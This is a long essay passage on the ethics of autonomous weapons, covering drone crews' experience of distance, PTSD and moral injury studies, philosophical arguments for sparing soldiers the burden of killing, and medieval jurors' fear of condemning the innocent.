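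Refusal is different because the outcome depends on who can change the rule. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that no one can use them as henchmen. That would stop a rogue colonel but not a government that had first made the shooting legal. The soldiers in Petrograd, by contrast, refused orders from the lawful authorities. And if one ruler controls both of the people whose permission Arkin's design requires, he can remove the restraint from every machine in the army at once. With human soldiers, he would have to win over or replace thousands of people, any of whom might talk to the others. Programmed refusal is therefore a check on a ruler only while the people who can remove the restraint are willing to refuse him.

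## What studies of drone crews show about distance and moral injury

People can be reluctant to kill only if they feel something about killing, and early critics of armed drones expected crews to feel very little. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* quotes a 2010 report by Chris Cole, Mary Dobbing and Amy Hailwood that warned of a "PlayStation mentality", in which operators would see blips on a screen instead of human beings and attack more readily. This prediction depends on physical distance from victims creating emotional distance, and the experiment in which students killed more ladybirds over a video link gives that idea some support.

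If distance dulled drone crews' sense of the gravity of killing, an officer at a remote base would already have lost most of that sense, and replacing her with an autonomous weapon would remove little more. Researchers have interviewed crews, given them questionnaires and searched their medical records.

### A crew's working day

Most of the evidence concerns the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, two large drones that carry cameras and missiles. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. In Campo's (2015) description of a strike, the sensor operator then keeps the camera on the target and may guide the missile with a laser, while both watch on separate screens. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, handles information about the target. Sixta Rinehart (2026) notes in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* that pilots are officers with long training, whereas some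 sensor operators join the American forces at 17.

Drone crews spend much of their time watching. A pilot in the Royal Air Force (RAF) told Lee that a crew might follow one man for weeks, learning when he ate and drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children and help his wife. After a strike the aircraft stays overhead, and the same pilot described seeing a man's family receive his body and a relative fall to the ground sobbing. Jets often cannot stay in the air long enough for their crews to see this. According to Sixta Rinehart, a Reaper's camera can show the site as if from about ten feet away.

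Drone crews drive home after a shift. One RAF sensor operator spent three days canoeing and abseiling with pupils from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner, and could do nothing about it. Duque notes in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* that troops returning from abroad can benefit from time to decompress before they see their families, which drone crews probably don't get.

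### Closeness through a camera

Between 2016 and 2018 Lee interviewed 66 current or former crew members from the RAF's Reaper squadrons and 24 spouses and partners. He argues that physical and emotional distance grew together for most of the history of air war. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and could not see the people they killed. By 2003 an RAF crew could launch a pre-programmed Storm Shadow cruise missile from more than 500 kilometres away.

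A Reaper crew is farther from its target than any of these, but Lee says its closest view is now much like McCudden's and lasts far longer. He calls this the *distance paradox*. Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, offer a testable explanation. They think the crew's attachment to the person on the screen is what matters, and that it depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches.

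Lee once sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile towards an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in flight, then said that his heart was beating out of his chest. Almost all the crew members Lee interviewed described something similar. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, Lee (2019) quotes one who had killed from both conventional aircraft and a Reaper, and who was surprised that his body reacted the same way.

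Joseph Campo, an American air force officer, spent a year studying drone pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74% of those he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, and their previous jobs and combat experience made little difference. All of them denied that the work was like a game.

The PlayStation prediction therefore looks wrong about most crews, although a heart could race for reasons other than the gravity of killing. Crews know that a small error may kill a civilian or an allied soldier, that senior officers are watching, and that colleagues may see the video at the next morning's briefing. Some crew members feel little. One very experienced member told Lee he was "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target, and another missed the thrill of the work after he left. Lee thinks such people are rare.

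What pilots do is better evidence than their heart rates. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that Campo found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire and did not, because they thought the situation did not call for it or the strike would do too much collateral damage. Those pilots acted as the officer did when the boy climbed into the truck. But the 22 cases mean little unless we know how often pilots had permission to fire, and a well-designed machine might also have held its fire to protect bystanders.

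Two of Lee's interviewees had reached a point where they could not kill even a lawful target. One, a sensor operator whom Lee calls Jake, had two men in view and a weapon that could hit only one. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live for another sixty years. Jake eventually adapted to killing. He told Lee he hated having taken life and hated that he seemed able to live with it. His case suggests that a decider's reluctance can wear off with repetition, even when he watches and chooses every time.

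### How many crew members have PTSD

Researchers at the US Air Force's school of aerospace medicine have surveyed drone crews several times. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used a standard checklist of 17 symptoms, such as disturbing memories and trouble sleeping. Operators rated from 1 to 5 how much each symptom had bothered them in the past month. The researchers counted those who reported enough symptoms of each kind, at a moderate level or worse, to match the diagnostic criteria for PTSD.

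*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) repeated a 2010 survey with the same checklist, but counted only people whose ratings totaled at least 50 out of 85. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed only operators who had been exposed in real time to at least one traumatic event.

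Other studies used different methods. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* used questionnaires about British crews' mental health, drinking and work. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (Wood, Chappelle and colleagues) added clinical interviews to the checklist. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the records of 678,548 enlisted American soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014.

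| Group | Method | PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,084 US Air Force operators | Checklist, matched to diagnostic criteria | 4.3% |
| 1,094 US Air Force operators | Same checklist, total of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| 715 US Air Force operators exposed to a traumatic event | Newer version of the checklist | 6.2% |
| British operators | Questionnaires | No probable cases, but 30% had milder symptoms |
| 85 US Air Force operators | Checklist and clinical interviews | No current cases due to remote warfare |
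| 2,856 enlisted US Army operators | Medical records | 3.3%, against 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |

The drop from 4.3% to 1.6% comes from the stricter way of counting, not from crews recovering. The two samples appear to consist mostly of the same people, since they have the same response rate and nearly the same numbers of men, women and people of each age.

All these rates are low for people at war. Chappelle and colleagues cite estimates of 10% to 18% for American troops returning from deployment. Nelson and colleagues found that drone operators had a 34% lower risk of a new diagnosis than other soldiers, after adjusting for differences such as age and time since combat. *Mental Health in Australian Defence Force Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Afghanistan* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2021) likewise found slightly lower rates of distress and PTSD symptoms among operators than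 among other Australians who had deployed.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about the effects of killing than they seem. The Australian drones in Afghanistan were unarmed. Many American army operators do reconnaissance, about 42% of those in the study had never deployed to combat, and Nelson and colleagues could not tell from a job code who had watched anyone die. A fairer comparison is with pilots who drop bombs from inside an aircraft. *Eye in the sky*, by Wallace and Costello, describes a study in which Otto and Webber compared the medical records of American drone pilots with those of other air force pilots. After adjustment, the two groups had similar rates of mental health problems. But the study found only three cases of PTSD among the drone pilots, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

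All these crews flew large drones, mostly from safe bases. Pilots of the small drones now common in Ukraine often work within range of enemy fire, so any distress they feel could come from danger to themselves as well as from killing.

### What crews will admit

When Chappelle and colleagues surveyed the 1,084 operators, medical records suggested that fewer than 1% of air force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis. That figure is lower than the survey's 4.3% partly because a checklist picks up people whom a clinician would not diagnose, and probably also because some operators are afraid to report symptoms under their own names. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder anonymously as in a screening that identified them.

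Aircrew have a particular reason to keep quiet about their mental health, because a doctor can ground them. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator quoted in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, said operators lose their flying status if they take a common type of antidepressant. He also said some doctors still don't believe people can have trauma if they never deployed.

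Nelson and colleagues accept that operators may play down their symptoms, and that the army may choose unusually resilient people for the job. Drone operators who took a screening test scored about the same as the other soldiers who took it. This suggests the records may miss some cases, although only 178 operators took the test.

Anonymous surveys have a different weakness, which is that the people who respond may not be representative. Commanders emailed the invitations to the two American surveys published in 2014, and about half of the operators did not respond. The most troubled operators may have been less likely to respond than others, or more likely. Operators who had already left because of what they had seen were not invited, which probably lowers the figures.

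The clinical interviews, which found no PTSD among 85 operators, fit a true rate of 1.6% better than one of 4.3%. A random group of 85 would include no cases about one time in four at the lower rate, but only about one time in forty at the higher. This is only a partial check, because the 85 came from two squadrons and an operator who fears for his career may say less to a clinician than on an anonymous form.

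### Killing or night shifts

In the survey of 1,094 operators, 11% reported high distress. When Chappelle and colleagues asked about the main sources of stress at work, operators named understaffing, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. None put combat among their top stressors. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely as others to report high distress.

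British operators also complained most about shift patterns and the timing of their work. About 41% reported potentially hazardous drinking, and 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. Wallace and Costello describe an early American study in which crews of unarmed surveillance drones were more exhausted and more cynical than crews of armed ones, a difference that killing cannot explain.

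The share of operators reporting high distress fell from 20% in the 2010 survey to 11% in a later one, so distress can apparently fall while the killing continues. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that the drop was partly due to more predictable shifts and to psychologists the air force had placed in drone units. They advise caution, since the first survey was on paper and the second online. Still, an air force that wants healthier crews has simpler options than autonomous weapons, such as hiring more people.

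Isolation adds to the strain. Feeling distant or cut off from other people was among the most common symptoms in the survey of 1,084 operators. Crews fight a war without the companionship of a deployment, and Duque describes a stigma against them in the armed forces, where some regard flying a drone as inferior to flying a fighter or bomber.

Killing can still matter a great deal to crews who report other things as more stressful. Someone who works nights every month and kills twice a year may truthfully name the nights as the greater stress, yet think the killings are by far the gravest things he has done. Crews who work longer hours also watch more violence, so the surveys cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

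In the 2019 survey, operators were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had more often watched enemy forces kill civilians, or more often felt that they shared responsibility for the death or injury of bystanders. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week were also more likely to meet the criteria. Felt responsibility is close to authorship, so this is some evidence that crews experience authorship from thousands of miles away and that it can hurt them.

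Crews can also suffer because they did not fire. One RAF crew member told Lee that a strike releases the tension that builds up beforehand. He said the trouble comes from having to hold fire because civilians are near, which leaves a dangerous person free to kill. Another pilot could not forget how powerless he felt when a hidden bomb destroyed a vehicle in the convoy he was guarding. Williams thought that people who dislike doing a terrible thing will do it less often. But a crew that sees itself as a protector may feel that the terrible thing is failing to strike, and its distress may make it more willing to fire.

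### What moral injury scales measure

Moral injury scales rely on people's own moral judgement, whereas a PTSD checklist records symptoms. The nine items on the Moral Injury Events Scale, for example, cover transgressions the person witnessed, transgressions the person committed by acting or failing to act, and betrayals by others. Two crew members who took part in the same strike could therefore get different scores if they disagreed about whether it was wrong.

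Moral injury is still an unsettled concept. For their 2017 review, Wallace and Costello searched for studies of moral injury in drone crews and found none. They also cite a conclusion that its effects are hard to separate from those of PTSD and depression. Lee worries that researchers now use the term so broadly that it explains little. According to the Special Operations Association of America, the main American psychiatric manual now includes moral injury under a code for matters that may need clinical attention but are not mental disorders.

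Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, gave the scale to about 370 people who work with American drones. They compared the answers with how often respondents had experienced 16 kinds of combat event remotely and how supported they felt by colleagues and leaders. Events that involved non-combatants, or that gave people a sense of responsibility, had the strongest links with moral injury, especially with having witnessed something wrong.

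Exposure to such events mattered about twice as much as support. Support from leaders was mainly linked to whether people felt betrayed. In some analyses it also seemed to protect people from the effects of what they had seen, but the pattern was weak and inconsistent. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses, so a few would look significant by chance, but they found more significant results than chance would predict. They suspect that people with the worst experiences may have left, which would hide part of the effect.

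In interviews with ten RAF Reaper personnel, the factors contributing to moral injury included poor psychological training and intense scrutiny as well as traumatic images. Lee suggests that moral injury is most likely in three situations: watching an atrocity without being able to stop it, seeing or doing something that violates one's core beliefs, and harming someone by accident. A mission intelligence coordinator whom Lee calls Jamie experienced the third. In 2011, after all the required checks, Jamie's crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives and accidentally killed several civilians. The crew then watched for hours as people removed the bodies.

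Neither kind of questionnaire measures how grave a killing feels to the person who did it. Suppose the officer kills the driver, who was in fact carrying rockets. She believes she was right and sleeps well, but years later she still thinks that ending his life was the gravest thing she has ever done. She would score low for both PTSD and moral injury, and so would an officer who felt nothing. Sixta Rinehart reports that the ethicist Adam Henschke counts such numbness as a second form of moral injury, but a numb officer would appear healthy on a scale that measures distress. Interviewers can tell these two officers apart, so Lee's and Campo's work is more useful on this question than the larger surveys, despite having fewer participants.

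The American defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a study that may provide better evidence. The Special Operations Association of America reports that the study must assess PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone operators and the intelligence staff who support them. For the results to be useful here, researchers would also have to ask crews how they regard the killings they think were justified.

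### From drones to autonomous weapons

The interviews show that distance alone does not stop people from feeling the gravity of killing. But drone crews both watch the target and choose to kill him, while an officer who delegates a strike to an autonomous weapon usually does neither. The effect of delegation on the officer depends on whether watching or choosing gives killing its weight, and studies of drone crews cannot separate the two.

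Wallace and Costello describe a survey of American intelligence staff who saw live images of combat but did not fly drones. These staff reported more distress than other personnel in the same units, but similarly low rates of PTSD symptoms (2.5% against 2%). Watching combat may therefore cause some distress even in people who don't decide whether to kill, though the jobs also differed in other ways.

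If watching is what matters, an army could require the colonel who approved a target profile to view a recording of every death. She might then think harder about the next profile. But she would be watching deaths she could no longer prevent, and Lee lists powerless watching among the likely causes of moral injury. The recordings might cause her much of a drone crew's distress without giving her the crew's power to hold fire. A live feed with a veto would give her that power, but only if she had time to use it.

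Evidence about people who choose without watching is harder to find. Lee assumes that the crew of an aircraft that launches a Storm Shadow is psychologically as well as physically distant from the people it kills. He also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who thought that bomber crews could deny to themselves that they were trying to kill anyone in particular. This is the closest parallel to the colonel, and it suggests that she would feel less than a Reaper crew does. But Lee interviewed Reaper crews, not missile crews. Researchers could put the same questions to both to find out how much of the gravity of killing people still feel when they decide to kill but never see the result.

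### Opposite conclusions from the same crews

The evidence from drone crews can support either side of the argument about autonomous weapons. Opponents can say that crews thousands of miles from danger still feel the gravity of killing and sometimes refuse to fire, so even a distant human decider is worth keeping. On their view, the serious loss comes when nobody thinks about the person about to die. Supporters can reply that armies harm their own people by imposing these feelings on them, and that a machine could spare them this harm.

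The studies don't fully support either side of the debate over autonomous weapons. Opponents need to show that feeling the gravity of killing changes what crews do, or that it has value of its own. Campo's 22 cases are some evidence that it changes what crews do, but the crew members who found it hard not to fire are evidence against this. Supporters need to show that crews' distress comes from killing, but much of it seems to come from night shifts and understaffed squadrons. Low rates of PTSD weaken the supporters' case more than the opponents', because a person can feel the gravity of killing without becoming ill.

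The two conclusions are also compatible, since the same feeling can both restrain a crew and harm it. Jamie told Lee that he had never wanted to injure or kill anyone who was not the enemy. A machine in his place might have spared him the memory of the civilians in that vehicle, but he said of their deaths, "You never forget. You never want to forget."

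## The case for sparing people the burden of killing

Critics of delegation can point to Jamie as someone who took killing seriously, but an employer might see a man harmed by his job. Armies issue helmets and armour to protect soldiers. If killing harms the people who do it, a machine that kills in their place could also count as protection.

People use the word "burden" for at least three things. One is illness, as when an officer has nightmares for months after a strike. Another is warranted guilt, as when she fired carelessly, killed a farmer and knows she was wrong to. A third is the work of deciding, which means watching a truck, judging whether she may kill its driver and being ready to hold fire. An officer can do this work well without falling ill or having anything to feel guilty about. Illness and warranted guilt can also occur without each other.

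### A duty to protect soldiers from guilt

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that an army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. He concluded that the army has a duty to use drones if they can do a job as well as crewed aircraft. He did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override it.

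Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student in philosophy, does extend it in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the American Philosophical Association. Drone crews are already fairly safe from the enemy. But they still face psychological risks, such as depression, and what Riesen calls moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful death. His argument runs as follows:

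1. An army should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal, psychological or moral risk.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers who make decisions about killing, and so the number who may become ill or culpable.
3. No other feasible measure reduces these risks as much.
4. An army should therefore use autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled weapons do on average, unless stronger reasons count against it.

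The argument only requires the machine to match human crews, so it is stronger if the machine kills fewer innocent people. Riesen claims that anyone who wants to ban such weapons needs reasons that outweigh this argument for them. He does not claim to have settled whether armies should use them.

To show that culpability matters apart from illness and death, Riesen imagines a proposed strike on a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders takes a secret vote. Even if the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel because its members would share the culpability for a mistake. He compares culpability to pain, arguing that it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel a hundred, because the badness of pain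 grows faster than its amount. If the badness of culpability grew with its square, for example, eleven units borne by one commander would have a badness of 121, while one unit borne by each of eleven panellists would have a total badness of 11.

This arithmetic works only if people who act together divide a fixed amount of culpability among themselves. If eleven people beat a man to death together, each is fully guilty of killing him. On that view, a wrongful vote makes at least six people fully culpable instead of one. An engineer who skipped one of several hundred tests does seem less culpable than a soldier who shot a civilian in panic, but that is because the engineer did something less bad, not because his colleagues took some of the blame.

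The panel also consists entirely of people. If sharing a decision protects those who make it, an army could have senior officers share decisions with drone crews, as the Ukrainian brigade's officers did when they conferred about Anitin's surrender. Conferring takes time that armies don't always have, but the panel example supports joint decisions at least as well as it supports letting machines decide.

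Shared responsibility can make people careless. Riesen accepts this about drone pilots but says it cannot affect an autonomous weapon, which behaves the same way whoever is responsible. That is true once the weapon is in the air, but people choose the target profile and the acceptable error rate beforehand. They may choose less carefully if they expect only a small part of the blame. Similarly, the participants who let a machine report their dice rolls became less honest before the machine did anything.

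### Damage to character

Virtue ethics is usually used to argue against autonomous weapons, but it can also support them. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar treat moral injury as both suffering and a deterioration of character. A soldier may, for example, stop trusting anyone or stop caring what he does. Cappuccio and colleagues think just institutions are committed to preventing this deterioration, so they ask whether armies must replace soldiers with machines.

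In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a chaplain in the United States Navy, reads them as holding that replacement is ethically imperative. They are more guarded in their abstract, where they ask whether autonomous weapons would prevent moral injury better than similar measures, and whether the weapons' ethical drawbacks make them unsuitable anyway. They weigh moral injury against moral deskilling and find "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

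Moral injury and moral deskilling both damage character. Soldiers risk moral injury when they take part in killing, and deskilling when they never have to decide whether to kill. Moral injury can devastate a few people, whom an army can identify and try to help, while deskilling would affect a whole profession slightly, perhaps without anyone noticing. Researchers have found little direct evidence of moral deskilling, so a virtue ethicist who had to choose between the two risks today would have more reason to fear moral injury. She might also try to avoid the choice, for instance by having fewer people make decisions about killing and giving them more time and better support.

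Peter Zimmermann and Jörg Ahrens, writing in Ethics and Armed Forces' *Moral Injury* (2025), describe tests of about 130 German service members who had served in Kosovo or Afghanistan. Those who most valued helping others had significantly more symptoms of PTSD and depression. The work may therefore do the most harm to the soldiers whom critics of delegation most want to keep as deciders. Recruiting people who care less would give an army healthier deciders, but they would be worse at deciding. Zimmermann and Ahrens reject keeping caring soldiers away from dangerous deployments, partly because those soldiers would feel stigmatised. Using a machine would at least spare caring soldiers without putting callous people in their place.

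### Danaher on tragic choices

Some decisions may be so hard that people are better off not making them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls a choice tragic if moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Whichever patient she saves, she fails the other, and that failure is a moral remainder of the kind Williams described. Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways.

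| Way of coping | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illusionism: persuading oneself that the choice is not tragic | Less distress, and no paralysis | It depends on ignoring the truth and may collapse |
| Delegation: having someone or something else choose | Relief, and perhaps a better-placed decider | It can overload whoever takes on the choice, and one's own moral agency may weaken |
| Responsibilisation: making the choice and living with it | Practice in moral agency | Distress, and blame that may be unfair |

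Delegating to other people can be cruel to them. Facebook's content moderators spare everyone else from seeing disturbing posts by looking at them all day, and some have found the work traumatic. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher argues that delegating to one can relieve people of the burden with less harm. But society has to accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice, because holding the person who delegated it responsible would return the burden to her. He therefore thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to trust, and adds that people must keep enough other occasions to exercise moral agency.

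Danaher's main examples are about sharing out scarce resources. If his argument also covers killing, it covers only some strikes. Killing a lone driver carrying rockets is not obviously tragic, since on the usual view he has no right to be spared, but killing him when a boy is sitting beside him would be. An army that followed Danaher would therefore use people for the clear cases and machines for the agonising ones, which is probably the opposite of what most people would want.

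Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, denies that delegation removes any responsibility. If hospital managers have a machine divide their budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. They can be right to do so without being responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. But unlike a machine, an arbitrator can explain the line and answer for it, so the comparison fails on the point that worries critics of delegation.

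Danaher also replies that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, so there may be little responsibility to lose. This is plausible for the doctor with one ventilator. But a bereaved family may want more than someone to blame. The farmer's brother wanted to know why the colonel had killed the farmer. Danaher suggests insurance funds could compensate people harmed by such machines, but money would not give the brother the explanation he wanted.

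Software can also make a tragic choice harder to avoid, because designers often have to state exactly how it should weigh one thing against another. Danaher accepts this, but says designers can also build systems that do not reveal the weighting, which may sometimes be preferable because they relieve people of the choice. In war, the weighting includes how many bystanders an army will kill to reach a target. An officer who sets that number still makes the tragic choice, but if the software learns it from examples, the army may kill bystanders at a rate nobody has considered. This relieves people in much the same way as illusionism, which seems to Danaher the least attractive of the three.

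### Whether the operator feels relieved

Riesen and Danaher expect delegation to relieve the person who delegates. Alexander thinks that people who work with a lethal machine may instead become "enmeshed" with it and feel responsible for deaths they did not choose. He draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool act together as a "collective". A marine cannot control a bullet after firing it, but he does not attribute the death to the bullet.

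Alexander's comparison with command is closer to the colonel's position. A company commander can't control what each marine does on patrol, yet she may feel responsible if one of them commits a crime, and a court may sometimes hold her responsible too. Alexander also adapts Williams's example of the lorry driver to a self-driving car. He expects the car's owner would feel regret if it killed a pedestrian, even if the owner was only a passenger.

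His evidence about soldiers and robots is less relevant. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. One team asked a repair shop to fix their robot's original parts instead of replacing them. These soldiers were attached to their machines, but a person can grieve for a robot without feeling guilty about anything it did.

In his dissertation, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Potential of Moral Injury* (2024), Alexander lists operators' attempts to shift responsibility onto the machine as a possible factor in moral injury. An operator might do this successfully for years and then stop believing it. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who suggests that many people who kill from a distance come to terms with it only long after their service, if ever. Alexander presents his analysis as a theoretical exploration, and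 says the only data on new military technology and moral distress come from drone crews.

If Alexander is right, delegation protects soldiers less than Riesen hopes, but soldiers would also still feel more of the gravity of killing than critics fear. Delegation could even leave the operator with both guilt about a death and no chance to prevent it. Jai Galliott, one of Cappuccio's co-authors, has suggested that taking the decision away from operators can cause moral injury if the machine acts against their values. By contrast, a drone crew that objects to a strike can at least refuse to fire.

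### Young soldiers and everyone else

Riesen objects that young adults carry a large share of the responsibility for killing. He hopes autonomous weapons will shift that responsibility, rather than remove it, to commanders, arms companies, governments and the international bodies that set the rules of war. For example, such a body might set a standard that allows too many civilian deaths for each fighter killed. If the manufacturer meets that standard and the operator uses the weapon as intended, Riesen would hold the body's members culpable for the excess deaths.

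There is a strong case that the burden of killing is now shared unfairly. A nineteen-year-old sensor operator did not start the war and has little power to end it. The minister who started it may never watch anyone die, and most voters will never know the operator's name. The operator is also younger than almost anyone else involved, so he will have to live with what he did for longer.

But the people above him may not feel the burden he is spared. Riesen writes that responsibility will move up the chain "and hopefully guilt", and the argument relies heavily on that hope. A programmer may never find out which deaths resulted from her code. When a reader suggested that whole communities are responsible for war, Riesen replied that only individuals can be culpable. Each voter would then have to feel the burden of a decision in which they had a tiny part, and it is at least as likely that nobody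 would feel it.

An army could also make the arrangement fairer without autonomous weapons. It could set a higher minimum age for crews, limit how many strikes each person carries out, and require the officer who approves a strike to watch it and give the final order. A person would still decide each case, though the work would fall to fewer and more senior people.

The burden on crews may restrain governments. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that people's unwillingness to become or remain drone operators limits how much force a government can use, and that the risk of moral injury may partly explain this unwillingness. Replacing the operators with machines would remove that limit. Riesen replies to a similar worry about safer wars by pointing out that it applies to every technology that protects soldiers, and he asks for evidence that autonomous weapons are different. There is also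 something wrong with keeping a job harmful so that few people will do it, just as there would be with opposing better body armour because it makes soldiers easier to recruit. Voters and parliaments have fairer ways to restrain a government, even if they do not always use them.

### Pain and the wound

The journalist David Wood met Nik, an American marine who had shot a twelve-year-old Afghan boy. The boy had been firing at Nik and his comrades. The editorial in Ethics and Armed Forces says that Nik was ethically, legally and tactically blameless, but he believed he had done something deeply reprehensible. Wood did not know what to say to him. Then another marine swore and agreed that it had been awful, and everyone nodded.

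The other marine did not tell Nik that his guilt was a mistake, though someone who wanted only to relieve him might have. Perhaps this was because Nik was right about something. He had killed a child, and even a blameless man who felt nothing about that would have failed to grasp what he had done. Similarly, although doctors treated Claude Eatherly, the Hiroshima pilot, as a psychiatric patient, Günther Anders took Eatherly's guilt as a sign that his conscience still worked.

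If guilt can be an accurate perception of what someone did, removing it is like removing pain without treating the wound. People born unable to feel pain burn and cut themselves without noticing. Similarly, an officer who took a pill to stop feeling guilty about a careless strike might well be careless again.

The comparison with the pill fits the officer who delegates less well, because she did not choose that strike and so may not be missing any perception of her own conduct. It fits the army better. If its weapon kills the farmer and nobody is troubled, the army has lost one way of noticing that something is wrong with its profile. Careful investigations might replace it, but someone has to care enough to order them. Guilt can also be mistaken. Zimmermann and Ahrens note that when a soldier is injured, the others often blame themselves for not protecting him. A machine that spared people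 such guilt would do them good without reducing their moral understanding.

In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre grants that if machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, which would be better from a purely consequentialist point of view. But he asks what kind of society could fight a war without anyone losing sleep over it. In another passage, which Alexander quotes, he says that someone should bear the moral burden of war and asks "what sort of people would we be" if we gave it to machines.

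Scharre's question is also uncomfortable for armies that use human crews. Most citizens already sleep soundly while their country is at war and a small number of soldiers lie awake. If a society has a duty to be troubled by the killing it orders, it cannot fulfil that duty by leaving the distress to its soldiers. Soldiers can, however, tell the public what they saw. Much of what the public knows about drone strikes comes from crews who talked, whereas a machine leaves only a log that somebody has to request.

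### Treating the illness and keeping the decision

The case for human deciders depends above all on people deciding whether to kill, because otherwise no one is the author of a particular death, practises moral skill or can hold fire. Deciders must also be able to feel guilt if they do wrong, though ideally they do nothing wrong. The case does not require them to become ill. Riesen's psychological argument is about illness, so whether it supports using machines depends on whether an army can reduce that illness while people continue to decide.

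There is reason to think it can, at least partly, since Chappelle and colleagues found that distress among American drone crews fell while the strikes continued. According to Zimmermann and Ahrens, the German armed forces now hold one-day seminars before deployments, in which a psychologist and a chaplain prepare soldiers for moral conflicts as well as stress. Therapists cover similar subjects in more depth, including how to deal with guilt, shame and anger. The editorial in Ethics and Armed Forces adds that forgiving oneself appears central to recovery. A soldier can forgive himself only for something he thinks he did wrong, so this kind of recovery need not change his judgement of the act.

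Teaching ethics may also help. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* recommends it as protection against moral injury, apart from any effect on misconduct. A soldier who understands why a killing was justified may be less likely to condemn himself for it unfairly. But such teaching could go too far and persuade him that a justified killing is nothing to think about.

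Machines would not prevent the moral injury Shay described, which comes from betrayal by those in authority. *Jus in Militaribus and Moral Injury* argues that American military guidance on moral decisions typically neglects this source of harm. An officer whose superiors lied to her, or abandoned her after she reported a crime, would be no better off if a machine had done the shooting.

Machines might leave people more time for the decisions that matter most. Christian Brose, in a passage of *The Kill Chain* (2020) that Alexander quotes, expects them to take over technical tasks so that more people can concentrate on the ethics of war. An officer who no longer has to steer a camera could spend longer considering the man it shows. Brose's point supports using machines to help her, provided that she still decides whether to attack him.

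Better care would not protect everyone. Zimmermann and Ahrens describe a typical soldier, based on several real cases, who comes under fire and sees violence against women and children. He stops sleeping properly but tells nobody, because he is afraid of being sent home and letting his comrades down. Some people will hide their symptoms, and others will not recover even with good treatment. An army that keeps human deciders when a machine could do the job asks them to accept that risk.

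## Judges, jurors and executioners: the same argument about punishment

Courts and prisons asked people to bear the burden of killing long before armies had drones, so their record is much longer than the one from drone crews, and it includes the use of some machines. They have found many ways to lighten the burden, and at times they have insisted that someone bear all of it.

### Jurors who feared for their souls

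Many medieval Christians believed that a judge who condemned an innocent man put his own soul in danger. The legal historian James Whitman, in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), argues that much of early criminal procedure grew out of this fear. In one kind of ordeal, a priest blessed a hot iron, the accused carried it, and people took the state of his hand some days later as God's verdict. On Whitman's account, this spared the man's neighbours from condemning him themselves. In 1215 a church council forbade priests to take part in ordeals. English courts turned instead to jurors, who were then thought to face the same danger if they condemned an innocent man.

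Theologians taught that a person in doubt should take the safer path, which for a juror's soul meant not convicting. But courts needed convictions, and Whitman thinks English judges in the late eighteenth century settled on telling jurors that only a *reasonable* doubt should stop them. A juror with a small or fanciful doubt could then convict and still hope for heaven. If he is right, the rule that now protects defendants was first meant to reassure jurors, and it probably made convicting easier.

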